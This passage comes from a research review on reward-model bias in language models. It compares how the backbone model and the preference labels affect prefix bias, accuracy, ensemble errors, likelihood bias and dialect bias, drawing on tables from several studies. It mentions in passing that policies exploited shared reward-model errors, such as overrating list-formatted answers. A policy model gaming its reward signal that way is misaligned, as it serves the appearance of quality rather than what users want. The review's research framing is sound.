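The two studies also found different tendencies in Qwen. As a policy, it put information ahead of feelings, while as a reward model it favored words about relationships. These results don't contradict each other, because the models differ in size and the tests measure different things, but they show that one test of values isn't enough to call a backbone warm or cold in general.

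### A bias that came from the labels

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, also changed the backbone while keeping the labels fixed, but reached the opposite conclusion. They added a short statement of identity, such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man.", to the start of a response and had the reward model compare two copies that differed only in this prefix. An unbiased model should prefer each version half the time.

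The main experiment used posts from a Reddit legal advice forum, where the preferred answer is the one with more upvotes. A reward model built on Llama 2 7B chose the version of an answer that began with "I am a woman." over the version without a prefix 98.8% of the time, and over the version that began with "I am a man." about 90% of the time. When only the worse of two real answers began with "I am a woman.", the model's accuracy fell by 18 percentage points.

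Kumar and colleagues repeated this with seven backbones. The table gives the average distance of the win rates from 50%, in percentage points (the maximum is 50). The last column gives the average change in accuracy when the gender prefixes were added to both answers in a pair.

| Backbone | Accuracy without prefixes | Gender: distance from 50% | Race: distance from 50% | Gender: change in accuracy |
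|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 350M | 70.6% | 43.9 | 32.2 | 4.2 |
| Flan-T5 Large | 79.5% | 47.9 | 48.4 | 11.0 |
| GPT-J 6B | 79.5% | 41.7 | 38.0 | 13.9 |
| Falcon 7B | 79.4% | 36.4 | 33.3 | 6.2 |
| Llama 7B | 79.1% | 45.4 | 40.9 | 9.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 79.1% | 44.1 | 36.6 | 5.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 81.9% | 37.4 | 33.5 | 5.8 |

A bias that appears with every backbone could still come from something that all the backbones learned in pretraining. Two other results suggest that the preference labels are the source. Before preference training, the backbones differed in their biases when asked directly which response was better. For instance, Flan-T5 Large strongly preferred "white" to "hispanic", and Falcon 7B had the opposite preference. After training on the Reddit data, the reward models shared a preference for "woman" over the other gender prefixes, and mostly shared one for "black" over the other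 racial prefixes.

The direction of the bias also changed with the data. On Anthropic's preference set, where the responses come from a language model, the reward models scored responses without a gender prefix higher, and they tended to score the racial prefix "white" higher than "black". This is strong evidence that the labels determined the direction, since the backbones were largely the same.

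The comparison before and after training is inexact because the measurement method changed. The leanings before training come from the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2" in a written verdict, while those after training come from a newly trained head. This change could explain some of the apparent convergence.

The strength of the bias also still differed between backbones. The change in accuracy was more than twice as large with GPT-J as with Falcon, although the two reward models were equally accurate without prefixes. Kumar and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each backbone, so these differences aren't clean evidence of inheritance. But they show that the two studies judge similarity by different standards. Kumar and colleagues call reward models similar if they favor the same prefix, while Christian and colleagues measure how far apart the rankings are. By the first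 standard, Llama and Gemma reward models might also count as similar, since the released ones usually rank some form of "love" first.

The labels probably outweighed the backbone's influence in the Reddit study and not in the other because the Reddit labels bear more directly on the prefixes. Commenters on an advice forum often describe themselves, and upvotes may reward this, so every backbone receives a similar signal about personal statements. Ordinary preference pairs may seldom contrast an answer about achievement with one about relationships. The amount of data can't explain the difference, since the Reddit sets each have on the order of 10,000 pairs, about a tenth of what Christian and colleagues estimate is needed to outweigh the backbone's influence on agency and communion.

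Kumar and colleagues also tested how much relevant labels can reduce these biases. They made three copies of each training pair, added randomly chosen prefixes to the two answers, and left the label unchanged, to teach the reward model that the prefixes don't matter. With a Llama 2 7B backbone, the preferences between the gender prefixes fell close to zero, though the model now clearly favored answers without any prefix. Accuracy on ordinary pairs hardly changed. Training with racial prefixes also reduced the gender prefixes' effect on accuracy, but by less than training with gender prefixes did.

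## How accuracy and errors follow the backbone's skills and training stage

A backbone can affect which mistakes a reward model makes as well as which values it favors. A reward model that judges code well but mathematics badly is also biased, because it may give high scores to well-written but wrong mathematical solutions. Researchers can measure this bias against correct answers, unlike a preference for love or freedom.

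### Forty backbones trained on the same answers

Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters. They trained each one on HelpSteer2, a small set of answers with human judgments, using both the usual Bradley-Terry training on preference pairs and regression. In regression, the model predicts people's ratings of an answer on attributes such as correctness and verbosity, and the score is a weighted sum of these predictions. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each backbone and measured accuracy on RewardBench, where guessing gives 50%.

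The table compares Meta's best Llama backbone in each size range with the best alternative.

| Size range | Trained on | Best Llama | Best alternative | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 billion | Pairs | 1B: 55.6% | Gemma 2 2B: 69.9% | 14.3 |
| Under 3 billion | Ratings | 1B: 67.8% | Qwen2.5 1.5B: 78.6% | 10.8 |
| 3 to 6 billion | Pairs | 3B: 56.9% | Qwen2.5 3B: 70.5% | 13.6 |
| 3 to 6 billion | Ratings | 3B: 77.7% | Qwen2.5 3B: 80.8% | 3.1 |
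| Over 6 billion | Pairs | 8B: 68.7% | Qwen2.5 7B: 76.1% | 7.4 |
| Over 6 billion | Ratings | 8B: 84.3% | Gemma 2 9B: 88.1% | 3.8 |

Ahrabian and colleagues report gains of 3% to 14% over the Llama models, which match these differences in percentage points. Part of the largest gain comes from size, because that Gemma model has twice as many parameters as the Llama model. But the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is close in size to the small Llama model, also beats it by about 11 points with either training method.

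Ahrabian and colleagues saw much more overfitting and instability when training on preference pairs than on ratings, so the results for pairs partly reflect whether training worked at all. A reward model built on Mistral 7B v0.3 reached only 54.5% with pairs, but 78.9% with ratings. The results for ratings are therefore better evidence of what each backbone contributes.

Models with similar overall scores can differ widely by subject. When trained on ratings, the Llama and Qwen models with 3 billion parameters differed by 3 points overall but by 26 on reasoning, where Llama was right on 59.3% of pairs and Qwen on 85.3%. Llama did better on safety, with 87.7% to Qwen's 82.0%, but that lead depended on the training method. When the models were trained on pairs instead, Qwen led on safety by 75.1% to 50.8%, and also on reasoning.

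*BaseReward* (2025) found a similar trade-off among reward models for images and text. With the same training data, a Qwen backbone was 9.8 points more accurate than an InternVL backbone on MM-RLHF, a test with images, but 8.2 points less accurate on RewardBench, which contains only text. Training on a mix of seven preference sets instead narrowed the gaps to 2.8 and 5.1 points.

### Predicting which backbone will work

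If a reward model inherits its backbone's skills, the backbone's scores on ordinary benchmarks should predict the reward model's accuracy. Ahrabian and colleagues tested this with about 30 benchmarks. Scores on several of them had a correlation of 0.8 or more with the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench. The best single predictor was ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, using examples designed to fool language models.

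A high correlation across 40 models doesn't guarantee that a benchmark can identify the best ones, because weak models can account for most of the correlation. The study therefore also measured how many of the best k reward models a benchmark would have picked. Single benchmarks did poorly at this when k was small.

They then fitted a regression that drops uninformative predictors. It kept the number of parameters and four benchmarks: two on programming, one on recognizing toxic text and one on following instructions. In lists of the top 5 to 10 models, the regression's picks overlapped with the actual best models 18% more on average than the best single benchmark's picks did. However, the final regression was fitted to the same 40 models it ranked, so the improvement may be smaller for new backbones.

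Ahrabian and colleagues also looked at whether the pretraining data had an influence. They computed the average log-probability that a model gave to the start of each of a million documents from GitHub, books, scientific papers, Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Adding the averages for the five sources to the regression cut its typical error from 3.2 to 1.7 points. These averages measure the training data only indirectly, because a stronger model predicts most kinds of text better, whether or not it has seen more of them.

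### Skills that follow the backbone and skills that follow the labels

Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models and varied both the labels and the backbone, which makes it possible to compare their effects. They used two sets of preference pairs, Tülu (about 270,000 pairs) and Skywork (about 80,000), and varied the learning rate and the number of training passes (one, two or three).

In most subjects of their test, RewardBench 2, a reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. The answers come from many language models, partly because reward models score text from their own backbone's family slightly higher. "Factuality" tests whether a reward model can detect false statements, and "focus" tests whether it can detect answers that don't address the question. The table shows the best run for each combination of backbone and labels.

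| Backbone | Labels | Mathematics | Factuality | Focus | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, first tuning stage | Tülu | 62.3% | 74.3% | 71.3% | 81.1% |
| Tülu 3 8B, first tuning stage | Skywork | 60.7% | 62.9% | 93.7% | 88.0% |
| Tülu 3 8B, first tuning stage | Both | 57.9% | 73.3% | 88.9% | 89.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu | 63.9% | 75.4% | 76.2% | 86.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork | 66.7% | 62.5% | 92.3% | 92.0% |
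| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 61.7% | 74.3% | 90.7% | 89.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Tülu | 64.5% | 69.1% | 76.0% | 78.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Skywork | 71.6% | 60.6% | 83.4% | 83.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Both | 71.6% | 74.7% | 81.4% | 79.8% |

Factuality depends mainly on the labels. With every backbone, the Tülu set gives a factuality score 9 to 13 points higher than the Skywork set, while the Skywork set gives higher scores for focus and safety. In mathematics, Qwen scores highest with each set of labels, and with Skywork or both sets it outscores 70-billion-parameter reward models built on Llama and Tülu.

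An analysis of variance roughly quantifies this. It covers the three backbones in the table and two later stages of Tülu 3, each with all three choices of labels, for 15 scores per subject. The labels account for 93% of the variance in factuality and 82% in focus, while the backbone accounts for 2% and 9%. In mathematics, the backbone accounts for 67% and the labels for almost nothing. In safety, each accounts for 46%, mostly because Qwen scores low whatever the labels. Three of the five backbones are stages of one model, so a more varied selection would probably give the backbone a larger share.

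Even in mathematics, Qwen's lead over Llama shrinks to 0.6 points, or one question out of 183, with the Tülu labels alone. The number of passes over the data seems to matter here. The Qwen reward model scored 70.5% in mathematics after one pass over the Tülu set, 64.5% after two, and 61.2% after three. The Tülu backbone, trained with the same learning rate, stayed between 60% and 62%.

The table above shows Qwen's two-pass run because it had the best average over all subjects. Further training on the same labels removed most of the backbone's advantage in one subject but barely changed the average. The experiment by Christian and colleagues on agency and communion left it unclear whether more labels or longer training narrowed the gap between backbones. The Qwen runs suggest that longer training alone can narrow it, though they are single runs on a small set of questions.

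Qwen's lead in mathematics also disappears in some newer reward models. Malik and colleagues tested the Skywork-V2 models, which share a training pipeline. The one built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.6% in mathematics, and the one built on Qwen3 8B scored 77.0%. On following precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter, the Llama model scored 66.3% and the Qwen model scored 50.0%.

### The effect of the backbone's training stage

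Both studies also compared reward models built on successive stages of Tülu 3, which starts from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. The table includes Meta's own instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B as well. The first two columns of results come from Ahrabian and colleagues, who did not train the pretrained model on pairs. The last two come from Malik and colleagues' reward models trained on both sets of labels.

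| Backbone | RewardBench, ratings | RewardBench, pairs | RewardBench 2, average | RewardBench 2, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 72.9% | – | 64.9% | 82.7% |
| Tülu 3 after example answers | 84.2% | 62.1% | 68.2% | 89.8% |
| Tülu 3 after preference optimization | 81.6% | 58.6% | 68.7% | 86.0% |
| Tülu 3 after reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 58.8% | 68.7% | 86.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 83.2% | 68.7% | 72.8% | 89.6% |

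The studies agree that instruction tuning helps but disagree about the later stages. Ahrabian and colleagues found that the later stages lower the score by 3% to 5% relative to the first tuning stage. Reasoning fell the most, from 85.8% to 78.5% accuracy. Malik and colleagues found that the average rose slightly while safety dropped by 3 to 4 points.

The amount of preference data may explain part of the disagreement. When Malik and colleagues used only one set of labels, the later stages did slightly worse on average, as in the other study. Across the three stages, the averages were 63.5%, 62.0% and 62.5% with the Tülu labels, and 66.7%, 66.0% and 65.2% with the Skywork labels. The loss disappeared only when they combined the two sets. HelpSteer2 is small, so training on it may preserve more of the difference between stages. But Malik and colleagues also tried more training settings on the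 first stage than on the others, which alone could raise its best score by a point.

Tülu's developers had used the Tülu preference set for preference optimization, so the later backbones had already learned from many of the labels that Malik and colleagues used for reward modeling. This earlier exposure could have offset a loss that appears with unfamiliar labels, such as those in HelpSteer2.

The tests also differ in content, since about 69% of RewardBench's reasoning pairs are about code and RewardBench 2 has no code section. If the later training stages mainly damaged the ability to judge code, only RewardBench would detect it.

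The drop in safety is less certain than it looks in the table, because it appears only with the combined labels. With the Tülu labels alone, the three stages scored 81.1%, 81.3% and 81.8% on safety. With the Skywork labels alone, the two later stages did slightly better than the first. Malik and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that reward models inherit the skills of each training stage, but it could also be chance variation in the runs with combined labels.

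In their results, most of Qwen's advantage over Llama in mathematics exists before instruction tuning. With the combined labels, a reward model built on the pretrained Qwen2.5 7B scored 68.3% in mathematics, compared with 61.2% for one built on the pretrained Llama. With the instruction-tuned versions, the scores were 71.6% and 61.7%. No such comparison is available for agency and communion.

Instruction tuning Qwen raised its reward model's average score from 68.2% to 73.3% but lowered its safety score from 83.1% to 79.8%. More than half of the gain in the average came from questions with several equally good answers.

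### Reward models that differ only in pretraining seed

Swapping Llama for Qwen changes the pretraining text, the architecture and the instruction tuning at once. One can isolate pretraining by comparing backbones that differ only in their random seed.

This idea came from work on ensembles, in which developers combine the scores of several reward models in the hope that their errors cancel out. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, made several copies of one pretrained model, gave each a different random head and trained each on its own random half of the preference data. The results were disappointing, and Gleave and Irving suspected that the copies made the same errors because they shared a pretrained model.

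Eisenstein and colleagues tested this suspicion in 2023 with the T5 backbones described earlier. The table shows how often two reward models picked the same answer out of 16. If they picked at random, they would agree about 6% of the time.

| Task | Backbone size | Same pretraining run | Different pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 69.5% | 44.7% |
| Summaries | 770 million | 65.1% | 39.4% |
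| Summaries | 3 billion | 56.7% | 40.0% |
| Dialogue | 220 million | 62.0% | 40.6% |
| Dialogue | 770 million | 57.9% | 41.3% |
| Dialogue | 3 billion | 54.7% | 43.6% |

Reward models agreed more when they shared a pretraining run, but the effect was smaller in the largest models. In dialogue, the largest reward models disagreed 45% of the time when they shared a pretraining run and 56% when they didn't. Most of their disagreement therefore came from the seed used in preference training, and the pretraining seed added 11 percentage points.

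The experiment also measured how far reward models overrate the answers they choose. For summaries, the largest reward models scored their top choice among 64 candidates 2.21 above the average candidate. Other reward models from the same pretraining run scored those choices 1.96 above average, and reward models from other runs scored them 1.68 above. Scoring with models from the same run therefore revealed less than half as much overrating as scoring with models from other runs (0.25 versus 0.53). The rest must come from errors common to reward models with the same backbone.

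Ensembles show the same effect. Eisenstein and colleagues selected summaries with the largest reward models, then used a bigger T5 reward model to compare them with summaries from the unaided policy. Summaries selected by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble of five from one pretraining run and 90.0% for an ensemble of five from different pretraining runs. For dialogue, the figures were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%. When a separate language model judged the outputs, varied pretraining again had an advantage for summaries, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly for dialogue.

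All these backbones were trained on the same text with the same recipe, so varying the seed can't cancel errors that come from the text or the recipe. Some errors remained in every ensemble, including a tendency to score answers formatted as lists too highly, which policies then exploited.

The experiment is three years old, and later studies of reward models don't seem to have repeated it, perhaps because pretraining many backbones is expensive. The ten heads in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* have only 20,480 weights in total, but they all use the same frozen features and share any errors in those features.

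### Later evidence on pretraining seeds

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, extended the idea using small models and no preference labels. They pretrained 278 networks, differing only in their seeds, on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two cities. The networks never saw the cities' coordinates. They then fine-tuned each network to calculate angles between lines joining cities. The cities in each training example were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and the main test mixed the two groups.

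The networks ended pretraining with nearly the same loss, and most did well on familiar combinations in the new task, with a median accuracy of 89%. On mixed groups, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Changing the fine-tuning seed usually mattered much less. This resembles the T5 result, where reward models had similar accuracy on familiar pairs but disagreed about new answers. It also explains why *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021), which measured accuracy on standard language tasks, described the variance from pretraining as generally small.

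Yang and Park also tested what a successful network has that an unsuccessful one lacks. They trained two unsuccessful networks to imitate a successful network's hidden states, and continued this training during fine-tuning. Accuracy on mixed groups rose to 28% and 27%. When the two networks were instead trained to imitate the successful network's next-token probabilities, their predictions became more similar to its predictions, but accuracy stayed at about 7%. Imitating hidden states also helped in two small language models from the Pythia family, but only with the deeper layers.

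This suggests that two reward model backbones can assign similar probabilities to words and still generalize differently from the same labels. Comparing word probabilities, as was done for Llama and Gemma, could miss biases that a reward head would pick up from the hidden states. The evidence is indirect, because neither the city task nor the Pythia test involved preferences.

Repeating the experiment with real reward models no longer requires new pretraining. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) lists several families of released models, including Pythia and DataDecide, in which the models differ only in their seed. DataDecide has one such family for each of two pretraining text collections, C4 and Dolma. Training reward models from both families on the same preference pairs would show whether changing the pretraining text shifts their scores more than changing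 the seed does.

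## Whether reward models favour text that is likely under a language model

A backbone could also bias a reward model towards text to which the backbone assigns high probability, whatever the text is about. Some answers are far more predictable than others of similar merit. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 language models each write 50 metaphors about time. The largest group of answers were variations on "time is a river", and a smaller group said that time is a weaver. A reward model would have a likelihood bias if it scored the river metaphor higher because it is more predictable, even though people liked both equally.

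More exactly, the hypothesis is that among answers of equal quality to the same prompt, the reward rises with the answer's log-likelihood under the backbone. A simple way to write this is

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + γ · s(x, y) + c(x)

where q is the quality that raters would see in the answer, s is its log-likelihood under the backbone, adjusted for length, and c(x) is the constant that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves free for each prompt. The hypothesis says that γ is greater than zero.

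### Why a simple correlation isn't enough

Good answers tend to be likely because most training text is grammatical and instruction tuning raises the probability of helpful replies. Suppose quality and likelihood have a correlation of 0.4 and a reward model measures quality perfectly. Its rewards will also have a correlation of 0.4 with likelihood, even though γ is zero.

Length can distort the correlation in the other direction, since longer answers have lower log-likelihoods. If raters like thorough answers, the reward will seem to fall as likelihood rises. Dividing the log-likelihood by length removes most of this effect, but not all, because later tokens are often easier to predict than earlier ones.

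The comparison also has to stay within one prompt, since c(x) is arbitrary. Pooling prompts can change the result a great deal. Fein and colleagues measured how strongly the scores of five reward models correlated with answer length, using 64 answers to each prompt. The average size of the correlation was 0.32 when they pooled all the prompts and 0.10 within prompts.

A positive γ wouldn't prove that the bias came from the backbone, because raters may prefer familiar wording, and a reward model with any backbone would then learn that preference. The evidence for inheritance would be stronger if the reward followed likelihood under the model's own backbone more closely than likelihood under other language models.

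### Common words

The simplest measure of how expected a word is, apart from any prompt, is how common it is in English. In their 2025 study of one-token answers, Christian and colleagues used regression to test whether the ten released reward models gave common words higher scores. They repeated the analysis controlling for each word's emotional tone, because positive words are more common than negative ones. The table shows how many of the ten models gave common words significantly higher scores.

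| Prompt asks for | Frequency alone | Controlling for tone |
|---|---|---|
| The best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| The greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| The worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

Christian and colleagues compare this to the mere-exposure effect in psychology, people's tendency to like things more after encountering them often. They suggest that word frequencies may carry over from the pretrained model into the reward.

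Controlling for tone weakens that explanation for the two positive prompts, because much of the apparent preference for common words was a preference for positive ones. The effect persists on the negative prompt but may have another cause. Many rare negative words are slurs or terms for extreme violence, which reward models often score very low, and a dictionary of emotional tone may not fully capture how offensive they are.

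A word's frequency is also a poor substitute for its likelihood given a prompt. Christian and colleagues found that common openings such as "The" and "A" dominated the probabilities that fine-tuned language models gave to possible answers. The reward models' top answers were more distinctive and included the rare word "sonder".

The frequency effect might not come from pretraining either. Common words also occur more often in preference pairs, so preference training can adjust their scores more often. Comparing reward models with different backbones would reveal little about the source, because all large language models learn similar word frequencies.

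### Likelihood relative to other language models

Fein and colleagues used a measure that separates what one language model finds likely from what most of them do. For an answer y to prompt x, they first calculated the log-likelihood per byte under language model m:

s_m(x, y) = log P_m(y | x) / (number of bytes in y)

In English text, a byte is usually one character. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens makes the figures comparable between models that split text into tokens differently. They then subtracted the median of the same quantity over the other models in a panel of ten:

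Δs_m(x, y) = s_m(x, y) − median of s_p(x, y) over the other nine models p

This is the panel-relative cross-entropy, signed so that higher means more likely. Suppose a 200-byte answer has a log-likelihood of −120 under Llama 3.1 8B, or −0.60 per byte, and the median per byte for the other models is −0.65. The difference is 0.05, so the answer is more typical of Llama than of the panel.

Fluent writing is more likely under every model, so the subtraction removes much of the confounding between quality and likelihood. It also removes any general preference for predictable text, so the measure would largely miss a reward that rose equally with likelihood under all ten models. The measure therefore tests whether a reward model specifically favours text that is likely under its own backbone.

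The panel consisted of instruction-tuned Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, including the backbones of four of the study's five reward models. The fifth reward model's backbone, the older DeBERTa, was not in the panel. Fein and colleagues scored 4,800 answers, two for each of 2,400 prompts from real chatbot conversations, and correlated the ranks of the rewards with the ranks of Δs for each language model.

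The correlations were weak. For each of the five reward models, the mean absolute correlation across the ten language models was between 0.08 and 0.12. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.37. Squaring them gives a rough estimate of the variance explained, about 1% for a correlation of average size and about 14% for the largest.

| Reward model | Own backbone | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 0.5B |
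|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.27 | −0.11 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.24 | −0.02 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.37 | −0.20 |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | – | −0.01 | 0.18 | −0.07 |

The reward models don't particularly favor text that is likely under their own backbones. Both Llama reward models have their second-highest correlation with Llama 3.1 8B, but so does the larger Qwen reward model, at 0.17, compared with 0.06 for its own backbone. The smaller Qwen reward model has a slightly negative correlation with its own backbone, while three of the other four reward models have small positive correlations with that backbone.

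All five reward models have their highest correlation with Qwen2.5 7B, which is not the backbone of any of them. They all correlate negatively with Qwen2.5 0.5B, a much smaller model from the same series. Differences in answer quality may explain this pattern. Text that a capable model predicts better than the rest of the panel does may be better or more sophisticated, while text that a very small model predicts relatively well may be simpler. The study didn't hold quality fixed, so it can't separate the effect of quality from a preference for a particular writing style.

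Fein and colleagues favor the explanation that reward models learn the characteristic phrasing of the language models that wrote the answers in their preference data. If so, the correlations would come from the preference pairs and not from the backbone.

The correlations remained significant when Fein and colleagues changed the panel, averaged by tokens or characters instead of bytes, or used the mean instead of the median. But all of these correlations combine the 4,800 answers instead of comparing only answers to the same prompt, so differences between prompts could have inflated or hidden an effect, as they did with length.

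### The same question in two dialects

Dialect allows a stricter test because it can make a text less predictable without changing its meaning. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) used 1,200 reasoning problems written in both Standard American English and African American English. Nine pretrained Llama, Gemma and Qwen models all predicted the African American English versions less well. Their average loss was 0.56 nats per token higher, which corresponds to a perplexity about 75% higher.

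Elle then had ten released reward models score the correct answer to each problem twice, once after the standard version of the question and once after the dialect version. If the reward followed the likelihood of the whole text, the standard version would always score higher. Five models scored the standard version significantly higher, three scored the dialect version higher, and two showed no significant difference.

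Which version scored higher also depended on the subject. Averaged over the reward models, the standard version scored 0.43 higher on programming problems, while the dialect version scored 0.08 higher on logic and 0.14 higher on planning. The difference in mathematics was not significant. These averages combine models with different score scales, but every model favoured the standard version in some subjects and the dialect version in others.

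Six of the ten reward models allow a closer comparison. Four come from Skywork's V2 pipeline, and two are AllenAI models built on the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. A positive gap in the table means the standard version scored higher. The last column divides the average gap by the standard deviation of the gaps, calculated from the published t-statistics, to make the models comparable.

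| Reward model | Average gap | Standardized gap |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.2 3B | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 4B | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B pretrained | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | −0.19 | −0.31 |

Within the Skywork pipeline, the two Qwen models favor the standard version and the two Llama models don't. The backbone may therefore affect how a reward model scores dialect, but likelihood can't easily explain the difference. The pretrained versions of all four backbones are among the nine language models that Elle tested, and all nine had a loss gap in the same direction, between 0.47 and 0.66 nats.

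The results for the AllenAI models support the same conclusion. Elle describes the change from 0.41 to −0.19 as a reversal after instruction tuning and concludes that the dialect bias is not a fixed product of the pretrained backbone. However, the two figures come from separately trained reward models, and without repeated runs it is unclear how much of the change is due to chance.

Another problem with using this experiment to test the hypothesis is that the dialect is in the question, and the answer is the same both times. The 0.56 nats measure how surprising the problem is, which is weak evidence of how likely the answer is once the model has read the problem. The two questions are also different prompts, so preference training leaves the constant c(x) free to differ between them. If the whole gap comes from that constant, the gap has no effect on which answers a policy learns to give.

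Elle also tested dialect in the answers by having the reward models score isolated tokens as answers naming the greatest thing ever. Tokens that appeared only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than tokens that appeared only in the standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". The difference was 0.27 standard deviations, and it had the same direction for all ten reward models when Elle combined its five dialects.

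If reward models simply penalized less common forms of English, we would expect the opposite result. But the two groups of tokens also differ in meaning and formality. "Calculate" is an odd answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, and Elle did not measure how likely each token was as an answer.

### The same answer in two dialects

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, compared whole answers in the two dialects. They tested 17 reward models on 1,843 RewardBench examples, after removing those involving code. They made the African American English versions by applying rules that change the grammar, then rules that change the spelling to reflect pronunciation.

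The reward models' accuracy was 4 percentage points lower on average when the prompts and answers were in African American English, and the drop was significant for 12 of the 17 models. One model correctly preferred a refusal when the user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in standard English, but preferred the answer that supplied a PIN when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

The errors suggest that the reward models scored the content less accurately. A fixed penalty for unlikely text wouldn't cause such errors, because both answers were in the same dialect and the penalty would largely cancel. Mire and colleagues think the scarcity of African American English in preference data may partly explain the lower accuracy.

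Their second test compared the two versions of each answer directly. All 17 reward models gave higher average scores to the standard version, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. This fits the likelihood hypothesis, but the converted text also contains spellings such as "uploat" for "upload". In earlier work, African American English speakers who checked the spelling rules rated the results only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The reward models may have penalized what looked like spelling mistakes, which raters would probably also dislike.

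To avoid this problem, Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of texts in which people had written both versions. Most were tweets with a standard English rewrite. The consistent preference disappeared. Six reward models scored the standard versions significantly higher, nine scored the African American English versions significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. The effects ranged from 0.34 standard deviations in favor of standard English to 0.65 in favor of African American English.

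Elle measured the likelihood of the same tweets, which make up 2,019 of the 2,365 pairs. For a typical language model, the perplexity per token was 2.9 times as high for the original African American English tweets as for the rewrites. Randomly deleting 5% of the characters from the rewrites raised perplexity by about as much. If likelihood strongly influenced reward, most of the 17 reward models should have scored the original tweets lower, but they didn't.

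The comparison isn't exact, because Elle's language models are mostly newer than the backbones of these reward models, and Mire and colleagues scored the tweets with an empty prompt, which is unlike anything in ordinary preference training. Some of the reward models are also implicit. Their score subtracts the reference model's log-likelihood, so text that is unlikely under both the policy and the reference model doesn't necessarily score low. All three models with "DPO" (direct preference optimization) in their names favored the African American English tweets, but even without them, the other twelve models were evenly split.

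Elle's measurements also cast doubt on likelihood as an explanation for the penalty on converted answers. Converting another set of texts to African American English with a related set of grammar rules made their perplexity 3.1 times as high. That is close to the figure for the tweets, yet the reward models consistently penalized only the converted RewardBench answers. The added spelling changes or the more formal setting may explain the difference.

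A third test by Mire and colleagues varied the dialect of the prompt. Language models usually adapt to the style of the preceding text, so an answer in African American English should be more likely after a prompt in the same dialect. The reward models still scored standard English answers higher after these prompts, but for 13 of the 17 the gap was slightly smaller than after standard English prompts. The largest reduction was 0.11 standard deviations. This is consistent with a small effect of likelihood, though it could also reflect a learned preference for answers that match the user's style.

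### Perplexity as a quality score

The hypothesis concerns answers that people like about equally, and open-ended questions have many of these. Jiang and colleagues collected 15 answers to each of 50 such questions and had 25 people rate every answer from 1 to 5. They compared the average ratings with perplexity under 56 language models, rewards from six reward models, and ratings from four language models acting as judges.

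All three kinds of score agreed less with people when the researchers kept only answers of similar rated quality. Agreement also fell on the answers that divided the raters most. The results were similar when 25 people judged which answer was better in each of 500 pairs.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models give different scores to answers that are equally good. A bias towards predictable text could be one reason. If a reward model scored the more predictable "time is a river" above "time is a weaver" while people liked both equally, its scores would agree less with people's judgments on such pairs.

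However, some of the drop is unavoidable. If individual ratings of an answer have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of 25 ratings has a standard error of 0.2 points. Among answers whose true quality differs by less than that, much of the variation in average ratings is noise, which no score can predict. Perplexity and reward both agreeing less with people therefore doesn't mean that they make the same errors.

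Jiang and colleagues compared perplexity and reward separately with human ratings, but not with each other. A more direct test using their data would be to count how often a reward model prefers the answer with the lower perplexity per byte when people rated both answers about equally. Measuring perplexity with the reward model's own backbone and then with other language models would show whether any preference is specific to the backbone.

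The existing evidence suggests that likelihood has at most a small general influence on reward. This is consistent with the match between word probabilities and reward scores for agency and communion, because shared associations in the backbone could produce that match without a general preference for predictable text.

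## Whether reward models favour text from their own model family

Even if reward models have no general preference for likely text, they could favor answers written by models from their own backbone's family. A Llama backbone, for example, might associate the way Llama models phrase and organize their answers with good answers.

Malik and colleagues tested this using reward models built on Tülu, Llama and Qwen backbones. They collected eight language models' answers to 977 chat prompts and ranked the answers to each prompt by each reward model's scores. They then averaged the inverse ranks of each language model's answers, so a higher average means better-ranked answers.

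The invented example below has two prompts and three language models, and takes the inverse to be one divided by the rank.

| Answers by | Llama-based reward model: ranks | Average inverse rank | Qwen-based reward model: ranks | Average inverse rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1, 1 | 1.00 | 1, 2 | 0.75 |
| Qwen | 3, 2 | 0.42 | 3, 1 | 0.67 |
| Tülu | 2, 3 | 0.42 | 2, 3 | 0.42 |

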